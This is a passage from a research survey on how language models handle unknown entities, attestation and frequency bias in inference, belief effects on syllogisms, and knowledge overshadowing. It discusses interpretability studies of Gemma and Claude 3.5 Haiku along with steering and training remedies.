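Ferrando and colleagues suggest that training for refusal connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The directions come from the base model, so this training probably did not create the signal. McKenna and colleagues also attributed attestation bias to pretraining, so both mechanisms could be present before a developer trains a model to act as an assistant.

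### How the signal affects recall

A model answers a question about LeBron James by collecting information from the tokens of his name, largely through attention heads, which copy information between token positions. Early heads combine the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads extract attributes from that token and carry them to the position where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, one of these later heads, in layer 18, promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and another, in layer 20, promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

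These heads gave more weight to the names of known entities than unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered the weight even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction raised it. The signal therefore seems to affect access to stored facts as well as whether the model declines to answer.

To check that this was not a general effect of steering, the researchers compared each direction with ten randomly chosen latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity direction raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-entity direction lowered it significantly more than nine. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the effect of the top unknown-entity direction exceeded that of only one of the ten, although the effect of the second-best direction exceeded that of nine.

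The attention result suggests that entity recognition may also contribute to attestation bias. McKenna and colleagues proposed that names act as indices to memorised facts. If recognising "India" makes facts about India easier to retrieve, an irrelevant fact could more easily influence a judgment of entailment. Ferrando and colleagues tested sentences and questions about single attributes, not inferences from a premise, so they did not test this possibility.

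They also asked the models, as a yes-or-no question, whether they were sure they knew an entity. The smaller Gemma model favored "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity latent made "yes" slightly more likely for unknown entities, and steering with the unknown-entity latent made it less likely for known ones. A model can thus contain a usable signal that it does not know an entity and still answer "yes" when asked.

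### Latents that predict wrong answers

Recognising an entity is different from knowing the answer to a particular question about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for latents that predict errors, using only questions that a chat model had answered rather than refused. They read the activations after the model had processed the whole question, just before it began its answer.

They ranked latents by a t-statistic, which compares each latent's average activity before correct and incorrect answers, adjusting for how much that activity varies. As before, they favored latents that worked across entity types. Most of the published numbers come from the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, because no suitable autoencoder was available for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The test leaves out players because the model refused nearly all questions about them.

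The best latent had an AUROC of 73.2, meaning that it would rank a random wrong answer above a random right one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With a cut-off chosen on separate data, it reached an F1 score of 72. This score is harder to judge because F1 depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If half were wrong, labelling every answer as wrong would score 67. Gemma 2 9B also had latents that differed between correct and incorrect answers.

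In ordinary text, the Gemma 2B latent was active on passages about undisclosed or missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Those passages concern what police or reporters don't know, so the latent doesn't represent only the model's own ignorance. It might represent the unknown in general, including cases where the model lacks an answer.

The scores also combine questions about known and unknown entities. Some of the latent's success may come from entity recognition, because a model is more likely to be wrong about unknown entities. A stricter test would measure how well the latent predicts errors among known entities alone, where recognising the name doesn't help.

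### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model from 30 million features, which are components much like the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

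In one test, the researchers prompted Haiku about which sport Michael Batkin plays. Given only an unfinished sentence, outside a conversation, Haiku completed it with pickleball. When a user asked the question in a conversation, Haiku replied with an apology that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

The graph for the apology showed two competing groups of features. Features for sports promoted the name of a sport, while features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" promoted the apology. Features that respond to the conversation format itself activated the "can't answer" group, which suggests that Haiku declines by default when a user asks something. A group of features for unfamiliar names also promoted the apology. A general feature for first names activated this group, so Haiku seems to treat names as unfamiliar unless other features counteract this.

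When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general ones for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "basketball."

The interventions mostly supported this explanation. Increasing the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Reducing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to change features by far more than their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they had found only part of the mechanism.

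The results in Haiku differ from those in Gemma. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the signal for unknown entities blocked answers even about LeBron James, while adding the signal for known entities changed little. In Haiku, activating the features for known answers readily produced invented answers, but activating those for unfamiliar names could not block a well-known answer. The two studies used different models, components and intervention strengths, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Both support the same general idea, but they do not establish a single circuit that all models share.

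The findings from Haiku may not hold for other prompts or models. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successful cases. Refusal also varies widely between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models were much more likely to decline to write a biography for a little-known name than for a famous one, but some never declined and always wrote a confident biography.

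### A misfire on a familiar name

Haiku also made an error of this kind without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the Anthropic study, it declined to name one.

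Several known-entity and known-answer features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and they partly suppressed the features for declining. Haiku declined once the researchers had substantially reduced the known-entity and known-answer features. For Batson, none of the known-answer features were active, and activating them made Haiku invent an answer. Haiku thus seems to have made the error about Karpathy because his familiar name prevented a refusal that would have been correct.

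*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example is slightly different because Haiku evidently had some relevant information about him but lacked, or failed to retrieve, the title of one of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues explain its choice of paper by its knowledge that he works on deep learning.

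The definition Ferrando and colleagues used for Gemma allows the same problem. A film counts as known if the model gets its genre and release date right, even if it gets the director, screenwriter, cast and running time wrong. A signal trained or selected to match this definition could correctly identify the film as known and still permit a false answer about its director. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of what it knows, or just makes a reasonable guess from the entities in the question.

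### Choosing to answer and choosing an answer

The account explains whether a model answers, but it was not designed to explain which answer the model gives. The examples suggest that other parts of the model determine that. For Michael Jordan, Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to "basketball". One depended on features specific to Jordan, and in the other the word "sport" promoted the names of sports in general. The model has no such specific features for Michael Batkin, so if it does not refuse, the general route can still produce a sport but contains no information about which one is his.

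In Karpathy's case, Haiku named a famous paper from the right field. Lindsey and colleagues call this a reasonable guess, which describes it in terms of plausibility. The choice could also reflect a frequent association between Karpathy and ImageNet, or the paper's fame. The known-answer features show why Haiku did not decline, but not which of these explanations accounts for the title it chose.

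Lindsey and colleagues also raise the possibility that the circuits that determine whether a model treats an answer as known differ from those that compute the answer, and they do not know how the two come to conflict. If the circuits are separate, better entity recognition could make refusals more accurate without making the remaining answers more accurate.

This limit matters most for tests of inference. As with the Bush item, the valid and invalid versions name the same entities, so a model cannot tell which version is valid by recognising them. Declining to answer would also be wrong, since the correct response is to judge the premise.

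To measure how much entity recognition contributes to inference errors, researchers would have to keep the entities the same and vary how plausible or familiar the claims about them are. Some studies attempted this in 2026.

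## 2024 to 2026: Inference bias in later models and attempts to remove it

Better entity recognition would probably not correct the inference errors that McKenna and colleagues found in 2023. Researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment on newer models and tried to remove the errors through training or steering. The retested models still showed both attestation bias and frequency bias, and a training method that removed most of the attestation bias left the models more dependent on word frequency.

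### Attestation bias in newer models

In their 2025 paper on entailment graphs, Cheng and colleagues gave the random-premise test to four open models. These were Mistral-7B, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The correct answer in this test is almost always no. The 2023 study had divided one rate of false entailments by another, whereas Cheng and colleagues subtracted them:

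AttBias = P(yes | hypothesis classed as true) − P(yes | hypothesis not classed as true)

A model that wrongly accepts 45 percent of attested hypotheses and 20 percent of the others has a bias of 25 percentage points.

| Attestation bias, in points | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt | After training on entailment graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
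| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The same subtraction gives 19 to 23 points for the three 2023 models, so the bias had not shrunk by 2025. The comparison is rough because Cheng and colleagues compared their models at a fixed accuracy of 50 percent. Since the correct answer on the test is always no, this presumably means they used a cut-off at which each model accepts half of the items. The 2023 models accepted less than a third on average, which limits the possible difference between the two groups more.

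Famous names caused trouble again too. All four models separated valid from invalid inferences best with the original names, less well with rare names and worst with frequent ones. For Llama 3 8B, the AUC fell from 66.9 to 61.8 and then to 59.1, where 50 is chance. (Cheng and colleagues did not use the normalised version of this score.)

The DeepSeek model was trained on long written chains of reasoning, yet it had the second-largest bias when it answered directly. To make the models reason first, each prompt included four solved examples with hand-written explanations that analysed the premise, then the hypothesis, then the relation between them. The bias fell by 3 to 11 points, but the AUC on the ordinary items also fell in all four models, by 0.9 to 4.6 points.

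That drop may be partly a side effect of the measure. The AUC depends on how well a model's confidence ranks the items, and a model that has just written an argument for an answer is likely to be very confident in that answer, whether or not it is correct. The AUC can therefore fall without the model making more mistakes.

Relative frequency bias also persisted. In a separate paper on word frequency, Cheng and colleagues divided the Levy/Holt items by whether the relative frequency of the two predicates favored the correct answer. The same four models scored 8 to 14 points lower on the items where it favored the wrong answer.

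All these findings come from fairly small models released by early 2025. They do not show how large the biases are in the leading commercial models of late 2026, which are far more capable and often reason at length before answering.

### New items and clues in the hypothesis

The retests also reuse a public dataset that may be in newer models' training data. To avoid this problem, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, collected 368 new inference items and tested eight language models on them in November 2026. However, they studied clues in the hypothesis, like the words Poliak and colleagues used to predict labels, such as "Nobody". They did not measure attestation bias.

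Their starting point was an odd finding about older models, which still did well on MultiNLI after researchers had deleted every noun from both sentences. To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (score before − chance)

RoBERTa, a small model trained on the task, scored 87.8 percent on intact MultiNLI items, where chance is 33.3 percent. With the nouns removed, its R of 72 corresponds to an accuracy of about 73 percent, though a human reader would often find these items impossible to judge.

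Every system that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent of its performance on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. This may be because the models had memorised MultiNLI, which is older and widely copied, or because MultiNLI hypotheses contain more clues.

The evidence for memorisation was weak. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from each item. They found the premises of 72 percent of the items in the first round of ANLI but only 21 percent of those in MultiNLI, yet results were less robust on ANLI. Within each dataset, items whose premises were found were no more robust than the others. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and those 7 were not all in the same direction.

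The new items test the same question on text that no model could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid the best-known clues. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels.

| Share of performance kept | Items in MultiNLI style | Items without the usual clues |
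|---|---|---|
| All nouns deleted (eight models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs left (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Deleting nouns leaves words such as "not" and "never" in place, and every model then did better on the items that contained such clues. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes those words, and the advantage reversed. This is good evidence that current models can pick up hypothesis clues even in unfamiliar text. They do not need the clues, however, because with complete sentences they were right on 93 to 98 percent of the clue-free items. The two kinds of hypothesis differed in length, and only one volunteer checked the label for most items.

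Deletion also pushed the models towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of MultiNLI items without nouns, compared with 52 percent when the nouns were present. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22 percent of its performance, but the figure rose to 49 percent when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from a general preference for one answer.

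A further experiment comes closer to measuring reliance on prior knowledge. BioASQ contains 1,519 yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, each with passages of evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers. Yet six language models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance when they received no evidence, most likely because they had learned the answers in training.

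The BioASQ result shows that the models can answer questions without the passages, which would reasonably worry an employee who asks a model about a staff rulebook. But like a high hypothesis-only baseline, it does not show that the models ignore the passages they receive. Replacing each passage with one that supports the opposite answer would test that directly.

### Using the bias to test an inference

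Liu and colleagues tried to use attestation bias instead of removing it. Their method, explicit inductive inference, builds on the observation that the bias does less harm when the premise is true. If a true premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true, so a model that relies on what it learned in training about the hypothesis will correctly answer yes.

The method has three steps:

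1. The language model replaces the names in the premise with others of the same type, choosing combinations that make the premise true as far as it knows.
2. It puts the same names into the hypothesis and judges each new pair.
3. The method pools these answers into one verdict on the original inference.

For the valid version of the Bush item, the new premises might be that Ronald Reagan was the Governor of California, Jeb Bush the Governor of Florida and Ann Richards the Governor of Texas. All three are politicians from those states, so the answers agree on yes. For the invalid version, they might be that Barack Obama resided in Chicago, Albert Einstein in Princeton and Sigmund Freud in Vienna. Only Obama is a politician from the place in question, so a model that looked up nothing but the hypothesis would say yes once in three cases. (These examples are invented.)

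Changing the names doesn't affect whether the inference is valid, and a famous fact about George Bush then has much less influence because it affects only one of several answers. Liu and colleagues report better results with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, including on items where relying on attestation would give the wrong answer.

The method estimates how often the hypothesis is true when the premise is, which is not quite the same as entailment. For example, the inference from "X was the prime minister of Y" to "X was born in Y" holds for most of the examples a model would generate, but Boris Johnson was born in New York and Golda Meir in Kyiv. Pooling would tend to accept inferences like this, even though the premise doesn't guarantee the hypothesis. That is acceptable under the probabilistic standard Thorstad defends, but a mistake under the one the dataset uses. Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge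 this by describing the result as a statistical conjecture.

They also concede that the method amplifies relative frequency bias. This is probably because every variant contains the same two predicates, so an error caused by the predicates recurs in each one, while errors caused by particular names can cancel out.

### Training on valid inferences with false conclusions

Cheng and colleagues instead changed the models themselves. They trained them on inferences that are valid but whose conclusions are usually false, such as:

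- Premise: Steve Jobs was assassinated in London.
- Hypothesis: Steve Jobs died in London.

A model that evaluates the hypothesis using memorized facts will output "no" here and be marked wrong. Because the names are random, the truth of a hypothesis is almost useless for predicting the label, so training does not reward the model for using it.

Writing thousands of such items by hand would be slow and might introduce the clues that crowd workers left in earlier datasets. Cheng and colleagues therefore took the inferences from an entailment graph, a network that records which predicates entail which others. A parser extracted predicates and pairs of entities from a news collection in which several outlets report the same events. A program then scored pairs of predicates by how often they occur with the same entities. If articles often say that a person "was assassinated in" a place and that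 the same person "died in" it, the two predicates probably describe one event. The resulting rule applies to any person X and place Y, and the last step replaces X and Y with random names of the right types. The training set had 5,500 valid pairs and 5,500 invalid ones.

Training lowered attestation bias more than step-by-step prompts did in all four models, as the table shows. If the comparison at equal accuracy worked as intended, the larger reduction is not just because the trained models answered yes less often. AUC on the ordinary Levy/Holt items rose by 2 to 7 points in the three smaller models and hardly at all in Llama 3 70B. On SNLI, which mostly has no named entities, the changes were within a point in either direction.

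The improvement was largest with frequent names, at 7 to 12 points. After training, none of the models did noticeably worse with frequent names than with rare ones, and three did slightly better. In 2023, McKenna and colleagues had suggested that extensive exposure to an entity interferes with new inferences about it. A modest amount of training on other names was enough to remove this interference, whatever it consists of. It seems that the models could already make these inferences before this training, but that what they had learned about the names influenced their answers.

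In their paper on word frequency, Cheng and colleagues tested models with the same kind of training and found a drawback. The table gives the models' AUC before and after this training.

| Model | Follows frequency, before | Follows frequency, after | Opposes frequency, before | Opposes frequency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
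| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Almost all of the gain was on items where the frequency rule gives the right answer, because random names removed the conclusion's truth as a clue but left predicate frequency as a very strong one. In the valid training pairs from the entailment graph, the hypothesis's predicate was on average nearly six times as frequent as the premise's, and in the invalid pairs it was less than a third as frequent.

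The way the program scores predicates may add to this. A common predicate such as "died in" occurs with many people and places, which will easily include most of those that occur with a rarer predicate.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that such training weakens a model's ability to reason from frequent predicates to rare ones, but their scores support only the milder claim that it mostly failed to help. On the opposing items, two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse, and every score changed by less than 3 points. A next step would be to select pairs so that frequency no longer predicts the label, and measure how much of the overall gain remains.

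### Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

The Levy/Holt items require knowledge of word meaning as well as logic, since a model has to know what "resided in" implies. Syllogisms require only logic, which makes it easier to examine how belief affects the answer. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

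They used 1,280 syllogisms, built from all 64 possible combinations of premises and ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They paired each premise combination with each category set twice, once with a believable conclusion and once with an unbelievable one. One valid argument is "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." An invalid one is "no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines."

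The table gives the share of arguments that the models labeled valid, in the same form as Evans and colleagues' 1983 results for students.

| Model and prompt | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answer | 100% | 29% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% |
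| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise each row as one number, the content effect. With A for accuracy, it is:

CE = ½ × [(A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable))]

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it was right on 100 percent of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60.9 percent of those with unbelievable ones, a difference of 39.1 points. For invalid arguments, it was right on 98.0 percent with unbelievable conclusions and 67.5 percent with believable ones, a difference of 30.5 points. The mean of the two differences is 34.8 points, so CE = 0.348. CE would be 0 if believability had no effect on the model's answers and 1 if it fully determined them.

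The content effect is a single number, so it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. The error closest to attestation bias here is accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B did this in a third of cases, but Qwen3-14B in fewer than one in ten. Qwen3-14B's content effect of 0.213 comes mostly from rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, which was also Chinchilla's main error in 2022.

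Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias. For Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell to 0.096. Across the ten models, it ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without step-by-step reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. Accuracy rose in every model, and the bias fell in all but Qwen3-32B, where it was small to begin with and did not change.

This result is much better than the one Cheng and colleagues got with step-by-step prompts on Levy/Holt. The difference in tasks could explain this, since a model can check the form of a syllogism line by line, but writing out the steps adds little when the question is whether one everyday verb implies another. The models and scores also differ, so the cause is uncertain.

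Reasoning does not remove every shortcut either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7. When nouns were removed, it kept a similar share of its performance on ANLI (38 percent) and MultiNLI (43 percent), unlike all the other models. But among the newly written items, it still did better on those whose hypotheses contained clues.

### A shared direction for "valid" and "true"

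To find out why belief influences judgments of logic, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the directions for truth and logical validity in the models' activations. They credit Marks and Tegmark with showing that truth has such a direction and Valentino and colleagues (2026) with showing the same for validity, but how the two directions relate was a new question. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, the paper by Valentino and colleagues, also proposes steering as a remedy.

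They obtained the direction for validity by Marks and Tegmark's subtraction method, comparing the activations just before the answer for arguments that the model called valid with those for arguments it called invalid. A second task asked whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true or false, and gave a direction for plausibility in the same way. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions a and b agree:

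cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and plausibility had average similarities of 0.53 to 0.64.

Two control tasks were used to test whether any two binary judgments would look this similar. In one, the model had to identify the broader of two categories, using the same words as the syllogisms. In the other, it classified requests as harmful or harmless. The similarities with validity were 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other, so neither shared vocabulary nor the binary format explains the agreement.

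Steering experiments showed that the overlap affects answers. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations changed its answers from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The validity direction likewise changed judgments of whether statements were true. In nine of the ten models, using the direction from one task on the other reversed more than three-quarters of the answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

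Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt and found that an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. Answering directly instead of step by step added 0.188, which is more than any realistic difference in similarity would add. Step-by-step reasoning did not make the directions significantly less similar, so a model can evidently judge arguments by their logic even when the directions still overlap.

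### What the shared direction might represent

The similarity could be partly a result of the content effect rather than its cause. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's own answers, which belief had already influenced. On the test items, about two-thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid when answering directly had believable conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those it labeled invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore reflects believability as well as any difference in perceived validity.

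This can't be the whole explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, the shares were nearly equal, at 53 and 49 percent, but the directions remained about as similar.

Another possible explanation is a general signal for an affirmative answer, since "valid" and "true" are both affirmative and "invalid" and "false" are both negative. The researchers took the activations at the last position before the answer, and steering worked only in the later layers, where the model might well be producing its answer. Neither control rules this out, because calling a request harmless or a category broader is not an affirmative answer.

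A better control would be an unrelated question, such as whether a sum is correct, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the answers. Reversing the question, so that the model had to answer "yes" when an argument is invalid, would also help distinguish a direction for validity from a direction for answering "yes". The regression gives some reason to expect more than a shared signal for answering "yes", since it is not obvious why such a signal would be stronger in the models that confuse logic with belief.

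The study also provides little evidence about the effect of familiar wording. Bertolazzi and colleagues define a plausible statement as one that is true in the real world, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word. One of their true sentences, "Some dogs are canines", is an odd thing to write, while "Some dogs are cats" is false although dogs and cats constantly appear together in text. A model relying on word association alone would probably not favor the first sentence, so these examples weaken that explanation. But nobody measured the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences, and the true ones could still have been more probable than the false ones.

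Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the training text, where valid arguments mostly have true premises. A model would then see few valid arguments for false conclusions and might never learn to separate the two properties. The entailment-graph training supplied thousands of such examples. Measuring the two directions before and after such training would show whether they move apart.

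### Steering the bias away

The last experiment tried to correct the answers without any training. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole validity task, did the same for the true-or-false task, and took the difference:

v = μ(validity task) − μ(plausibility task)

Adding 1.5 times this vector while a model judges an argument should push the model's activity towards that typical of judging logic. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent.

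The published content effect is the model's average accuracy when belief and logic agree minus its average accuracy when they conflict. The published overall accuracy is the mean of those two averages, so both can be calculated. Before steering, Qwen2.5-32B was right in 99 percent of cases where belief and logic agreed and 64 percent where they conflicted. After steering, the figures were about 86 and 79 percent. The model's answers depended much less on belief, but its accuracy fell nearly as much in the first group as it rose in the second. Step-by-step reasoning left slightly more bias than steering did, but raised overall accuracy to almost 95 percent.

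Qwen3-14B appears to have done far better, with accuracy rising from 86.5 to 96.7 percent and the content effect falling from 0.213 to 0.043. The 96.7 figure is doubtful, because the paper also gives 96.70 for the model's step-by-step reasoning without steering, while its appendix gives 98.47 for that condition. One of the identical figures may be a copying error, but the appendix shows the accuracy after steering only as a curve, without an exact number to compare.

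For both models, the researchers also chose the layer that lowered the bias without reducing accuracy much. Unless they used separate items to make that choice, the published results are likely to be somewhat better than the same vector would achieve on new arguments.

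## 2025 to 2026: Frequent associations that displace known facts

A common association can override something a model knows or has just read. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. When asked how likely a dead cat is to be alive after someone puts it in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly answered 0 percent. When the prompt instead listed the contents of the box, starting with a dead cat and something radioactive, the model answered 50 percent. That is the usual answer to the original thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

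The word "dead" determines the answer to both questions, but the longer one has more text that resembles the familiar puzzle, so "dead" may affect the answer too little. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, "Happy New" should lead to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". A model that gives too little weight to "Groundhog" will predict "Year", the usual ending of phrases that begin with "Happy". If X is the words that two prompts share and x is the part that distinguishes them, the prediction P(answer | X, x) moves towards P(answer | X).

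### Training on common and rare sentences

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In the 2025 paper, they trained models on artificial text to measure what makes the effect stronger.

The text consisted of random tokens, so no model could know anything about it beforehand. Each set contained several sentences with the same shared tokens and the same ending, plus a rarer kind of sentence with those shared tokens but a different ending. A short distinguishing sequence in each prompt indicated which ending was right. The researchers varied three quantities:

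- Relative popularity, P, is the number of sentences with the common ending divided by the number with the rare one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. It ranged from 1 to 100.
- Model size, S, ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

The error measure R compares how often a model gives the common ending when it is wrong and when it is right:

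R = P(common ending | rare prompt) / P(common ending | common prompt)

If a model gives the common ending to 36 percent of the rare prompts and 90 percent of the common ones, R is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues found that R increased roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)  R(L) = β log(L / L_c)  R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The other letters are constants. P_c, for example, is the popularity at which the line reaches zero. The researchers illustrate relative length with the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is". Only one of its seven words, "singer", rules out the country's leader, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. Describing North Korea at greater length increases L because "singer" is still one word. In their example, the longer prompt changes a model's answer from a real singer to Kim Jong Un.

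The paper plots the fitted lines but does not give the constants, so this example for popularity uses invented numbers. Suppose R is 20 percent at a ratio of 2 to 1 and 60 percent at 100 to 1. Multiplying the ratio by 50 adds 40 points, so α is about 23.5 points for each factor of ten. At 10 to 1, the formula gives 20 + 23.5 × log 5, or about 36 percent. Another factor of 50 would take the line to 100 percent at 5,000 to 1. Ordinary text contains much larger imbalances, so a formula of this kind can only hold over a limited range.

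Zhang and colleagues also used the lines fitted to results from the artificial text to predict error rates after fine-tuning on invented facts in English. In one task, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and models tended to answer "Dubai" for all of them. The predictions had an average relative error of 8 percent, which would be the error if the predicted rate were 27 percent and the actual rate 25 percent.

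Larger models made more of these errors, as they had on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions. But the models came from several families, so they differed in more than size. The paper is also unclear about their training. The main text describes training every model from scratch on 19.6 million tokens, a table gives 1.96 million, and the appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same artificial data. If some of the models had already had ordinary pretraining, the effect of size is even harder to isolate.

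### Whether the model had learned the rare fact

A model may give the common ending because it never learned the rare one, in which case nothing has displaced a known fact. The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose offers some evidence on this point. It compares the full prompt with a copy in which the decisive word is masked, and scores each possible answer y by the difference:

score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt without the word)

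Qwen, for example, named the Canadian Yoshua Bengio as a famous African researcher in machine learning. Suppose Bengio's probability is 0.4 with the word "African" in the prompt and 0.5 without it, while an African researcher's is 0.1 with it and 0.01 without it. Ordinary decoding picks Bengio, but the subtraction picks the African researcher, because adding the word makes that researcher's name ten times as probable.

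This raised the share of correct answers on the artificial sentences from 20.8 to 46.8 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 21.6 to 49.5 percent for Mistral-7B, without further training. The models had therefore retained some information about many rare endings that they did not normally produce. About half of the answers were still wrong, and the models may never have learned some of those endings.

Zhang and colleagues also used two existing datasets in which the prompt conflicts with what a model has learned. In one MemoTrap task, the model has to end a proverb with a new word, such as completing "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". Llama-2-7B gave the requested ending 28.8 percent of the time, and the subtraction raised this to 41.9 percent. Familiar wording is a likely cause, since people often write the proverb with its usual ending.

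Each NQ-Swap question comes with a supporting sentence in which another name replaces the true answer. A model that follows the sentence should give the new name. Llama-2-7B did so 8.5 percent of the time, or 26.8 percent with the subtraction. Unlike the BioASQ experiment, which only removed the evidence, this test shows a model failing to use evidence it received. But the scoring required an exact match, so some faithful answers with different wording may have counted as errors, and the model dates from 2023.

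### Elon Ganor and Elon Musk

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of the competing association. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who founded several companies. The model gave a much higher probability to Elon Musk.

Their method takes the activation from which the model predicts the next word and compares it, layer by layer, with the model's internal vector for each word in its vocabulary. It keeps the words that fit best. To connect one of these words, v, to another, w, the researchers find the prompt token most closely associated with v, replace it with an unrelated token and run the model again. The strength of the connection is the drop in the probability of w:

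Ω(v ⇒ w) = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | changed prompt)

For example, if changing one token of the prompt lowers the probability of "Musk" from 0.6 to 0.2, the connection has a strength of 0.4. In the Ganor case, general descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur" appeared alongside "Musk" in the map for the last layer.

Comparing layers can also reveal when the wrong reading takes over. In one prompt, the word "river" indicated that "bank" meant the side of a river, but a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters answered as if it meant a financial institution. At layer 15, the words that best fit the model's activation still concerned rivers, but by layers 23 and 27 words such as "money" and "finance" were prominent. Bhatia and colleagues measured the share of the activation's overall fit that came from words matching the intended reading. At the last layer, this share had a correlation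 of −0.86 with errors.

That correlation is less informative than it seems. A model computes its answer by comparing the last activation with the same word vectors, so measuring the fit at that point is nearly the same as reading the answer. A strong correlation at a much earlier layer would be better evidence that drift leads to the error.

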